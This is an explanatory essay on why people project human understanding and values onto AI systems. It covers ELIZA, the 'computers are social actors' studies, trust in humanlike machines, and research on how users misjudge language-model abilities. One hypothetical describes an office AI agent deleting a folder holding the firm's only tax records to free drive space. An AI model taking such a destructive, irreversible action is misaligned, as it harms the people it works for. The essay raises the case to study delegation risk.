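# The risk of projecting human understanding and values onto AI systems

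## What does it mean to project human understanding onto an AI?

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as understanding, feeling or intention, to something that is not human. People do it with pets, storms and cars, and since the 1960s they have done it with computer programs. Projection is narrower. It means assuming, without evidence from the machine itself, that the machine understands a situation or values things as a person would. Even if the assumption turns out to be right, it is still projection because the person made it without that evidence. Someone who assumes that an artificial intelligence (AI) system understands things as a person does may let it make decisions that require human understanding.

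### ELIZA and its users

The standard early case is ELIZA, a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. The user typed a sentence, and the program typed a reply. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly rephrases a patient's remarks as questions. In the sample conversation in *ELIZA* (1966), a woman types that her boyfriend made her come here, and the program replies "Your boyfriend made you come here". When she adds that he says she is depressed much of the time, it replies "I am sorry to hear you are depressed".

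The program behind this was simple. It scanned each sentence for keywords from a list, and the largest list Weizenbaum had tried held about fifty. Each keyword came with templates for taking a sentence apart and stock phrases for building a reply from the pieces. Given the input "You are very helpful", for example, the program first swaps "you" for "I", which gives "I are very helpful". It checks this against a template for "I remind you of", finds no match, and then matches it to a template for "I are" with anything on either side. It inserts the words after "are" into a stock phrase and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". It would do the same with any other words after "are", whatever they meant. When a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed a filler such as "Please go on" or brought back something the user had typed earlier.

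That last device produced the most impressive line in the published conversation. Near the end, the woman types only "Bullies", and the program prints "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you ..." The program had found no keyword in her line, so it used a reworked copy of her earlier sentence about "my boyfriend", stored for such cases, and the result reads like a therapist making a connection. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, told readers that any other continuity they had noticed in the dialogue was an illusion, because every other reply responded only to the line just before it.

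Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can appear to know nothing without seeming strange. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that it is the speaker who makes this assumption and then credits the partner with "all sorts of background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability". Up to a point, the speaker will even preserve this impression by inventing more complicated reasons for odd replies.

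Joseph Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that his program ELIZA was not human. A year later he described how his secretary, who had watched him build it and knew what it was, typed in a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that brief contact with a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This tendency later became known as the "ELIZA effect", which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined in 1995 as people's susceptibility to reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into words that computers string together.

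It is unclear how many people were really taken in. Weizenbaum gave no counts, and his accounts of the secretary's story differ. In the 1967 version she asks for permission to try the program, but in a recording played on the podcast 99% Invisible, he invites her to his office and sits her down at the keyboard. A wish for privacy doesn't prove a delusion either, since people also want privacy to write a diary. *If software is narrative* (Natale, 2018) argues that the anecdote spread because it conveyed a whole theory of computers as deceivers in one short scene. It also points to the sociologist Sherry Turkle's different reading, that users kept the illusion going because they wanted to. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, compared archived and printed versions of the conversation and found signs that someone had tidied the text before publication. Weizenbaum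 also instructed his users to imagine a problem, pretend to be talking to a psychiatrist and stay in the role. He admitted that the replies deteriorated quickly when they left it.

Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, goes further and disputes the program's purpose, arguing that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines. According to Shrager, Weizenbaum outlined experiments on this question but never ran them. Shrager also attributes the illusion to interpretation, the ordinary process by which people assign meaning to everything they meet, rather than to an abnormal lapse. If he is right, "delusional" was the wrong word, but the effect is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on gullibility. The evidence supports the modest claim that some users treated a program with a few dozen keywords as though it understood what they told it, and that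 at least one did so while knowing how it came about.

### Understanding and caring

Someone who reads "I am sorry to hear you are depressed" from a program may believe both that the program knows what depression is and that it cares. People often run these beliefs together, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) includes both understanding and concern in its definition of anthropomorphism, among the things people read into AI systems. But a person can have either one without the other. A good swindler understands the victim very well and does not care, while a small child may care a great deal about a sick parent and understand nothing about the illness.

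They can occur separately in machines too, though how much this matters depends on the kind of machine. A narrow AI system does one kind of task, such as classifying images or driving on mapped roads. A language model learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it, and companies now also use these models to operate software and other tools. An AI agent takes actions on a user's behalf as well as giving answers. Delegation means letting a system make or carry out a decision without a person deciding each case. Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, causes, time and other people that lets humans handle situations nobody prepared them for.

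Suppose an office asks an AI agent to free up space on the shared drive, and the agent finds a folder named "old" that holds the only copy of the firm's tax records. The agent might delete the folder because it doesn't understand what the folder is and the name suggests rubbish. Or it might understand what the folder is but delete it anyway to free space, because it gives no weight to the firm's interests. The firm loses its records either way, but teaching the agent more about offices and taxes would prevent the loss only in the first case.

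Understanding is also a matter of degree, which makes projection harder to spot than the ELIZA stories suggest. Weizenbaum argued in 1967 that no human being fully understands another. He said people understand each other "to within acceptable tolerances", and that what is acceptable depends on the purpose. By then he had written a second ELIZA that could calculate. When a user told the program that a ball had a radius of 10 and asked for its area, it asked whether to treat the ball as a circle. The user said no, so it asked whether to treat the ball as a sphere, and when the user said yes, it printed the result. Later, when the user said that a globe is a sphere, the program did the calculation without asking. Weizenbaum was willing to call this understanding, for that purpose.

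It need not be an error to say that a machine understands something. The error is to see a program handle the area of a ball and assume that it also knows that balls roll, or that a child may be running after one. Weizenbaum's 1966 test still helps guard against this. He wrote that the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one hears shows understanding, and that keeping a conversation going shows very little.

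### From clever behavior to failure

The risk builds up in four steps:

1. A machine does something clever.
2. People conclude that it understands the situation, and often that it cares about the same things they do.
3. On the strength of that belief they give it control over an outcome.
4. A case arrives that nobody foresaw, and the machine handles it in a way that no sensible person would.

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who had discussed programs like ELIZA with Weizenbaum, developed his own conversational program and saw it as a tool for treatment. As Natale recounts, Colby and two colleagues wrote in 1966 that a computer system designed for the purpose could handle several hundred patients an hour. Such a system would have given control over people in distress to a machine that relied on keywords.

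People can also give a machine control without any such proposal. Freire and colleagues observe that AI differs from other things people anthropomorphize because people act on its suggestions and decisions, and weigh them much as they would a human's. A manager who approves every recommendation a system makes has in practice delegated the decisions to it, even if they are still officially the manager's.

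Misplaced trust in an AI does its damage in cases nobody foresaw, because people come to trust a system by testing it on the situations they can think of. When it behaves cleverly in those situations, they assume it understands as a person would. But a strong record on familiar cases is least informative about the unforeseen ones. The same inference is safer with a human expert, since a person who handles familiar cases well usually brings common sense to strange ones.

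Each step from clever behavior to failure raises its own questions. Psychology bears on why people see a mind in a machine, how they judge from one performance what it will do next, and whether they assume it shares their values. Whether they are wrong to attribute understanding to it depends on the machine. Today's systems may understand a good deal, in which case people can make the opposite mistake and deny an ability the system has. An AI that does understand people may still not act on their values. Giving an AI control raises the questions of whether it should first have common sense and what could keep people's trust in line with its performance. The resulting failures can be studied in the record of systems that had control but no common sense.

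### The warnings of Mitchell and Weizenbaum

In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, an essay that the New York Times first ran in November 2018, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) argued that the greatest danger of AI systems was that "we will trust them too much and give them too much autonomy" without fully knowing their limits. She considered this more dangerous than the superintelligent machines that some people worried about.

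Mitchell based her case on the failures of programs of the time. Google Translate rendered "I put the pig in the pen" in French as though the pen were a writing instrument. When researchers pasted a small elephant into a picture of a living room, vision programs misclassified other objects in the room. Programs that played a video game at a superhuman level failed when someone shifted the virtual paddle slightly. None of this would trouble a person, so anyone who judges a machine by human standards will expect it to cope as well. A human player that good, for example, would adjust to the new paddle in seconds. Mitchell traced the failures to a lack of common sense, which in her account includes knowledge of how the world works and of the goals and likely behavior of other living creatures. She wrote that researchers had tried for decades to give machines such knowledge, with little progress.

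Weizenbaum had seen the same danger from the user's side. In 1966 he noted that people increasingly made important decisions in response to computer output, and that his program ELIZA showed how easily a machine could create the illusion of understanding, and so perhaps of judgment that deserved belief. "A certain danger lurks there", he added. When he responded to Colby's plan for computer therapy in 1967, he argued mainly that the unsolved technical problems were so large that nobody would manage it for a very long time. By 1976 his objection was moral. He asked whether it really helps people to prefer therapy from machines to therapy from other people, and, as Natale reports, he held that there are tasks a computer should not do even if it can.

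*Computer Power and Human Reason* extends this to decisions in general. Weizenbaum granted that artificial intelligence might be possible, but he argued that calculation could not replace judgment, which he thought draws on compassion and wisdom that a computer will always lack. He concluded that people should not leave important decisions to computers. His example was the Vietnam War, in which officers had relied on computers to select bombing targets without knowing why the machine had picked one hamlet over another.

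Mitchell and Weizenbaum both wrote about systems far weaker than those of 2026, which matters more for her argument than for his. Mitchell objected to giving autonomy to programs that did not understand their situation, so her warning loses force to the extent that newer models do understand it. Weizenbaum's claim that some tasks belong to people does not depend on the machine being stupid, so better programs do not weaken it and may make it more pressing. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever point out that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but persists with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that this does not show that the impression is correct, since better performance could just strengthen the ELIZA effect.

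## Why do people see a mind in a machine?

Many drivers have pleaded with a car that would not start, but people don't treat all objects as if they were human. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo tried to explain this difference in *On seeing human* (2007). They proposed that people are more likely to attribute human traits to a thing when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit it, when they want to understand and predict it, and when they lack company.

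### Three factors in one conversation

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has quarreled with her sister and doesn't know how to apologize. The reply opens with "I completely understand", adds that kind words often matter most, drafts a message and offers further help. Phrases like these turn up in real chats. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) identified 17 kinds of humanlike behavior, including expressions of empathy, apologies and remarks about the system's own thinking. They studied 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public collection and the answers to 100 prompts of their own. They chose half of the 2,000 replies for containing words such as "I" and "you", so their work shows which phrases occur but not how common they are. When they asked directly about inner states, the models often produced a disclaimer about having no feelings, which a user who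 never asks may never see.

To make sense of the reply, the woman needs some idea of what produced it, and the most familiar idea is a person. She has known people, and herself, since early childhood. When she writes "I completely understand", she usually has understood something, so she reads the reply the same way. She may not know that the reply came from a network of numbers, which training on text has adjusted until it produces likely continuations. Even an engineer who knows this can't easily use it to predict the next reply.

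People think of a machine in human terms more quickly when it resembles a person. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026), a robot's humanlike shape, voice or gestures can have this effect. A chatbot resembles a person mainly in its language, which used to be good evidence of a mind. Descartes thought the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to use words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances, and until recently no machine could do this. Freire and colleagues compare seeing a mind in a chatbot's language to seeing a face in a cloud, and call it "linguistic pareidolia".

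The woman also wants to know what will happen next. The suggested message might make things worse with her sister, and the chatbot might lose track of the quarrel if she asks a follow-up question. Treating the chatbot as a sympathetic adviser gives her quick predictions, and many will come true, which encourages the habit. On the three-factor account, people are more likely to see an unpredictable thing as human when they are anxious about it or have a strong need to predict it. Someone about to act on the advice therefore has more reason to imagine a mind behind it than someone trying the chatbot out of curiosity.

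Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo predict that people see more humanity in things when they lack a sense of connection to other people. Suppose a woman messages a chatbot late at night, just after falling out with her sister. It replies at once, politely, and entirely about her. Her wish for company probably does more to convince her that the chatbot cares about her than to convince her that it knows anything about sisters.

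The three factors can all be at work whether or not the chatbot understands the quarrel, so the account is useful for explaining projection. The invented evening illustrates the account but does not test it. Because it is easy to find a motive in hindsight for almost any case of anthropomorphism, the account's value lies in predicting who will anthropomorphize more, and when.

Some researchers also give an evolutionary reason why people so readily see agents. As Freire and colleagues recount, the psychologist Justin Barrett argued that mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal, so evolution would favor people who err toward seeing an agent. This is hard to test directly, but people do see agents on very little evidence. In a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers watched a film of moving triangles and circles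 and described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape.

### Politeness to a computer

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford reported that people apply social rules even to machines they know to be machines, an idea they called "computers are social actors". In a later essay for Communications of the ACM, Nass traced the best-known experiment to his two-year-old son's questions about why people are polite to dogs. People tend to judge someone's work more kindly to that person's face than when a third party asks. Nass wondered whether they would treat a computer the same way.

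*Are people polite to computers?* (1999) presents two studies. In one, 30 Stanford undergraduates, all experienced computer users, worked one at a time with a computer that showed them 20 facts about American culture and then tested them with 12 questions. The computer told every student that eight answers were right, and after each question it displayed praise for its own teaching. The students then rated the session on 21 items, with adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly". Ten did so on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room and ten on paper.

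Students who answered on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6 on the index of positive ratings, compared with 4.5 for those who answered in the other room. The choice of computer accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in ratings, which is a large effect. The program had no face or voice and never referred to itself as "I". Nass reported that participants adamantly denied being polite to a machine. He found the same pattern in a version with a spoken voice.

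Nass and Moon reviewed a series of such experiments in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) and concluded that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", meaning out of habit and without asking whether the rules fit. They found, for instance, that people apply gender stereotypes to computers. Nass and his colleagues distinguished this from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious belief that the machine has human qualities. The distinction matters for delegation because a person can be polite to a machine without thinking it understands anything. But if social habits don't depend on belief, telling people "this is only a program" may not stop the habits.

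The effect may not be as universal as Nass thought. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the text version with 132 participants in the Netherlands, following the original scripts. Participants gave the computer an average rating of 5.7 whether they rated it on the same machine or in the next room. Heyselaar attributes the original effect to novelty. The Stanford students of the early 1990s used computers for email and word processing, so a computer that praised itself was strange to them, while students in 2022 had grown up with computers that did much stranger things.

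Another possible explanation is that the original effect was smaller than it looked, since the comparison rested on 20 people. Heyselaar also concedes that participants may have been polite to both computers because they assumed the two shared data online. Both Dutch groups rated the computer about as highly as the polite Stanford students had, which fits that possibility, though ratings made almost 30 years apart are hard to compare.

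People often treat machines less socially than they treat each other, even in studies that find social behavior toward machines. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to engage and appease an interviewer they believed was human than they did a computer interviewer. *One size fits all?* (2026) used a standard measure of consideration for others to test how people treat robots, and found that they acted less considerately toward robots than toward humans.

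Whether the original effect holds for language models is an open question, and the answer depends on what caused it. People's social responses to chatbots should fade as chatbots become ordinary if the cause was novelty, but should last if it was humanlike cues. Nass listed the cues he thought responsible, including language, voice, signs of emotion, attention to the user and the filling of human roles such as teacher. The desktop computer in the politeness experiment had few of these cues, while a voice chatbot has nearly all of them. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that the effect still holds for language models, on the grounds that they are a new technology and have richer social cues than a desktop computer.

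### Does a humanlike machine win more trust?

Trusting a computer can cause harm, unlike being polite to one. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group drove an ordinary car. The second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The third had the same self-driving car, but with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice that delivered much the same script. Iris drove no better than the nameless car, so its driving could not explain any extra trust people placed in it.

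After about six minutes, the participants rated how much they trusted the car, how smart it was, and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit all but one of them. The researchers reasoned that people who trusted the car would stay calmer, so they recorded heart rates and had 42 students rate how startled the drivers looked on video.

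Such effects are usually measured by d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, with 0.5 counting as medium and 0.8 as large. Compared with people in the nameless self-driving car, those with Iris thought the car had more of a mind (d = 0.65) and stayed calmer in the crash (d = 0.68). They also blamed the car and its makers less for the crash (d = 0.44), which the other vehicle had clearly caused. They trusted the car more on a measure that combined ratings with bodily reactions (d = 0.48).

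The drivers' own ratings of trust, however, were not significantly higher. The evidence for a difference between Iris and the nameless car therefore comes mostly from heartbeats and startled faces. A friendly voice might keep people calm in a crash without changing their opinion of the driving or their willingness to rely on the car. Looking away from the road is closer to careless reliance, and drivers in both self-driving cars did so less than 3 percent of the time.

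Researchers can vary a language model's humanlike traits separately. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues did this with 115 people, whose average age was 21. They instructed a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal amounts of each trait. For 58 participants they varied warmth (friendliness) and competence (capability and coherence). For the other 57 they varied cognitive empathy (inferring what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Each participant discussed one assigned topic with the chatbot at all nine combinations of levels. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges, and the experiment measured trust only through these ratings.

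| Trait, raised from minimal to maximal | Change in perceived human-likeness (points) | Change in trust (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | no significant effect | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no significant effect |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, without making the chatbot seem more human. People can evidently trust a machine a good deal without seeing it as a person. The car experiment is consistent with this. Its questions about the car's "mind" mostly concerned abilities a driver needs, so there too people trusted a machine that seemed capable.

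Trusting a machine because it seems capable is reasonable if it really is capable. The trust gained from warmth is harder to justify, because a friendly tone is not evidence that an answer is right. The same is true of cognitive empathy. A phrase like "I completely understand" might add half a point of trust to a message about a quarrel without improving the advice. These gains came almost entirely between the minimal and medium levels, so they may reflect distrust of a cold chatbot more than special trust in a warm one.

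Kadambi and colleagues report d = 0.72 for the effect of competence on trust, but their formula gives half the value that the car experiment's formula would, so it is safer to compare the changes in points. They also conclude that personal topics such as relationship advice strengthened the effects, but the evidence is weak because topic explained little of the variation and no two topics differed reliably once they corrected for the number of comparisons.

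Humanlike design may also make people worry less about security. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (KU News, 2026) describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users by Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and his team. Users who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk in it and were less inclined to give it up. Human-likeness lowered perceived risk mainly through enjoyment rather than directly, and the drop became steeper as people grew more comfortable. Chen suggests that users judge a system by how it makes them feel because they cannot inspect what it does with their data.

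This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody assigned users to a more or less humanlike assistant. People who like gadgets may enjoy an assistant more and worry about it less, whatever its voice sounds like. The survey measured what users thought about risk. KU News reports the direction of the links but not their size.

Together, the three studies suggest that humanlike cues can raise trust, or lower worry, even when the machine's performance hasn't changed, but the increase is modest and depends on how researchers measure it. None of the studies recorded people handing over a decision they should have made themselves.

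### Children, cultures and experts

Most of these experiments used university students, who may not be typical. Young children tend to attribute richer mental lives to robots and voice assistants than older children do. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025), 23 children aged five and six made up stories with a parent and with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4. In interviews afterward, the children attributed fewer mental abilities to Fluffo than to the parent, but still gave it fairly high scores for perceiving things and for knowing and understanding. The children may have been partly playing along, since the researchers had introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains. Some of their answers were also partly true, because Fluffo did respond to what they said.

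Culture affects which social rules people carry over to machines. Nass reported that American users gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different one. Japanese users also returned the favor to a different computer if it was the same brand. They seem to have treated the brand as a group and felt obliged to all its members when one had helped them.

Culture may also affect which human traits people project. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Nicolas Spatola and others, who asked participants how plausible they found various interpretations of scenes between humans and robots. Among East Asian participants, a stronger belief that objects can have life or spirit made them more likely to attribute thought to the robots, but had no effect on whether they attributed emotion. Among Western participants, the same belief made them more likely to attribute emotion, but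 had no effect on whether they attributed thought. If this holds for AI systems in general, the belief could lead users from one culture to overestimate what a system understands and users from another to overestimate how much it cares.

Technical knowledge does not seem to protect people either. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that programmers in his own field gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" before they had shown that those parts did anything of the kind. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". A program runs exactly as before if the programmer replaces such a name everywhere with an arbitrary label. The word means something only to human readers, who bring their own knowledge of what understanding involves. McDermott thought that a researcher who used such a name assumed what he was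 supposed to prove with the program, and was likely to fool himself before anyone else.

McDermott proposed giving a component of a program a neutral name, "G0034", and then seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it carried out some part of understanding. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, a famous program from the 1950s whose name had caused a lot of excitement. He suggested that "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been more accurate.

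McDermott described a habit he saw around him but did not measure how often it misled anyone. Freire and colleagues note that experts still describe AI systems in terms that take for granted the understanding or agency in dispute, and engineers now speak of a model's "attention", "memory" and "reasoning". Ordinary grammar may add to this. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents the program as a speaker who means something. McDermott wanted researchers to earn a name like "UNDERSTAND" by first showing what the program could do under a neutral label.

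## How do people judge what an AI can do?

A demonstration of the kind McDermott asked for covers only a few tasks, but a language model can attempt almost any task that a user can describe. Users try it on some questions and guess how well it will do on the rest. They have made such guesses about other people all their lives, and they tend to use the same rules for machines.

### Why a hard success is good evidence about a person

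Someone who sees a stranger solve a calculus problem will trust that stranger to split a restaurant bill. Calculus uses arithmetic, and schools teach arithmetic first, so almost everyone who can do calculus can also do arithmetic. In most subjects, people who can solve the hard problems can also solve the easy ones.

The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this way of thinking the "Ability Model", which they took from the theory behind standardized tests. The model assigns each person one level of ability in a subject and each task one level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that success on a harder task is stronger evidence of high ability, and that failure on an easier task is stronger evidence of low ability.

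Suppose a strong student gets 95 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80 percent and 10 percent. A teacher finds an unsigned answer that one of them wrote. The teacher learns little from a correct answer to an easy question, because both students usually get those right. The strong student is six times as likely to get a hard question right, so a teacher who started with even odds should be 86 percent sure that the strong student wrote a correct answer to one. The weak student is four times as likely to get an easy question wrong but only about twice as likely to get a hard one wrong, so a wrong answer is stronger evidence of the weak student when the question is easy.

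These judgments depend on a single scale of difficulty that holds for everyone. A language model did not go through school, and nothing in its training on text requires it to master easy things before hard ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) describes models that can add 50-digit numbers but fail at "Add 3913 and 92", and may then get it right when the user types "3913 + 92 =". No person has that combination of abilities. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the general point in *The Language Instinct* (1994), where he wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

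### When people choose the questions

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, coined the term "human generalization function" for the rule people use to infer, from an AI's answer to one question, how it will do on another. They write it as b(x | x′, f), a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after seeing how it answered question x′.

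These beliefs matter because people decide what to use a model for. A benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, fixes the questions in advance. A business owner who likes a model's summaries of meetings may go on to let it answer customers' emails, which no benchmark planned for. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's performance on the questions that people choose to give it:

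performance = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x)), summed over all questions x

The term t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 otherwise, and h(x | f) is the share of the model's work that question x makes up. These shares depend on the model because people give it the questions they believe it can answer, whereas on a benchmark they are the same for every model.

This can make a better model perform worse. In an example from the paper, both models answer all arithmetic questions correctly. Model A can do nothing else, and its users know it. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Its users see that it is good at mathematics and trust it with all three subjects. Suppose they ask about each equally often.

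| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | used, correct | not used | not used | 100% |
| Model B | used, correct | used, wrong | used, correct | 67% |

Model B does at least as well as Model A on every question, so it would score at least as high on any benchmark. It scores lower here only because its users misjudge it. Vafa and colleagues prove that whenever one model matches or beats another on every question, some pattern of use would give the weaker model the higher score, provided that neither model gets everything right or everything wrong. They do not show that such reversals are common.

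Model B can also be more useful despite its lower score. Given one question of each kind, Model A answers one correctly and leaves the other two to its user, while Model B answers two correctly and one incorrectly. Model B is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Model B may therefore be fine for a student checking homework, but not for an engineer calculating the load on a bridge.

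### What people infer from one answer

To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks. They included questions on topics such as law, literature and mathematics, as well as puzzles meant to be hard for language models.

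Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change anyone's beliefs, so the researchers favored pairs that were more likely to in later rounds of the survey. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether a belief would change. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People's inferences therefore follow a pattern.

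According to BERT's predictions, people revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46 percent of the time) than after a correct one (32 percent). For example, a correct answer to a basic question about color should hardly affect how well people expect an AI to answer a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably would change their expectations. The Ability Model implies the same, since only the wrong answer gives much information about ability.

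Vafa and colleagues next compared these expectations with the answers of eight language models, using BERT's predictions in place of human beliefs. The score for each question is yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where b is the predicted belief that the model will answer correctly, y is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and α sets how much wrong answers count. The score is higher when belief is strong and the model is right, or when belief is weak and the model is wrong. An α of 1 represents users who accept even odds of an error, and an α of 99 represents users who demand 99 percent confidence before they rely on a model. The researchers then averaged the scores and scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1.

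When users required only 50 percent confidence, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst, 0.466. GPT-4 still led when the required confidence was 90 percent. At 99 percent, GPT-4 was last at 0.379 and Alpaca was first at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which leads them to use the models too widely when mistakes have serious consequences.

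The reversal is weak evidence for this conclusion. All eight scores at the 99 percent level lie within 0.013 of each other, and they come from a sample of 500 pairs of questions, so the order could be due to chance. At that level almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to the average probability people give to those answers being wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that people would give a model a better than 60 percent chance of being right on questions it got wrong, and this was nearly as true of Alpaca as of GPT-4. There is clearer evidence that people could not foresee the errors of any of the models. But even this result depends on BERT's estimates of what people believe, and nobody in the survey had to rely on a model for anything. Newer models have also long since replaced all eight.

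In one case from the survey, participants saw that an unnamed language model had correctly answered what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on. This raised their expectations that it would correctly answer which of two people had done something clearly wrong, one who had stuck a knife in someone's heart or one who had taken away a son's games for skipping school. When the researchers put both questions to Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, it got the one about Hume right and the other one wrong. A person who knew Hume's moral theory would find the second question very easy. The researchers picked this example to illustrate a failure, so it does not show how often such failures happen, but the participants made the kind of inference that would lead someone to trust a machine with a moral decision.

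### Projecting human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux propose a reason why people's guesses about AI go wrong. People assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for the machine. The two economists write the difficulty that a person attributes to a task, when an AI has to do it, as a mixture:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

The number λ is the degree of projection, ranging from 0, where the person judges the machine on its own terms, to 1, where the person judges it entirely as if it were human. People can project their own preferences as well as difficulty, and *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) treats this as a separate phenomenon.

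To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schoolchildren. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5, answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for the adults. It missed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost every adult could solve.

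The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on a selection of the problems, and another 222 to predict the success of a randomly chosen person. They paid for accurate predictions. People expected ChatGPT to get about 90 percent of the easiest problems right and about 65 percent of the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. For every 10-point increase in human difficulty, expectations fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and by 6 or 7 for a person.

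The gentler slope for ChatGPT was almost the same as the slope Dreyfuss and Raux found among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the human test-taker. People may therefore have thought of ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics, rather than projecting only part of human difficulty onto it.

Participants also learned from single answers as the Ability Model predicts. They estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one of the hardest problems, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and estimated again. Going by the average effect of difficulty, seeing it solve a problem that most people fail raised their estimate by about 13 points more than seeing it solve one that nearly everyone gets right. A failure on an easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one, but neither difference was justified for this version of ChatGPT.

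Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call this a bias. Most users know very little about how a model works or what it learned from, so it is natural, and may even be rational, to start by guessing from human performance. A user who ignored human performance and judged every kind of task separately would avoid the error but learn more slowly, and might miss useful applications.

### Using the AI for everything or for nothing

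Dreyfuss and Raux argue that experience may not correct a bad first guess about an AI's abilities, because what people see of an AI depends on what they use it for. Suppose an AI beats a firm's staff only on tasks that people find hard. The firm would do best to use the AI for those tasks and leave the easy ones to people.

If the firm's managers fully project human difficulty onto the AI, they can't settle on this arrangement. Over-adoption happens if they see the AI beat people at hard tasks, conclude that it must also be better at the easy ones because it has more ability, and hand over everything. Its mistakes on the easy tasks then lower their opinion of it, but its successes on the hard tasks raise that opinion again, and on balance they may still rate it above the staff. Under-adoption happens if the managers start out pessimistic and never use the AI, so they never see evidence that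 would change their minds. It also happens if they try the AI, see too many failures on easy tasks and give it up altogether, even though it would have done better than people on the hard ones.

An experiment tested the part of this argument about over-adoption. Participants saw 60 mathematics problems one at a time and chose whether a human or an AI should solve each. The colors of the problems showed how hard they were for people, who got 78 percent of the easy blue ones right and 23 percent of the hard green ones. The AI got 66 percent of each right. After each choice, participants saw whether it had succeeded and earned a little money if it had. At the end, they decided who should solve 10 more problems of each color. The best choice was people for blue and the AI for green, which would give about 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using the AI on everything.

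The researchers presented the AI in two ways. Fifty-nine participants met "Morgan", which had a name and a humanlike logo and appeared to type out its answers. Another 58 dealt with a "black box", which the instructions described without any reference to a person. In the Morgan group, 34 percent ended up using the AI for everything, compared with 15 percent in the black box group. Fifty-five percent of the Morgan group made the best choice, compared with 73 percent of the black box group.

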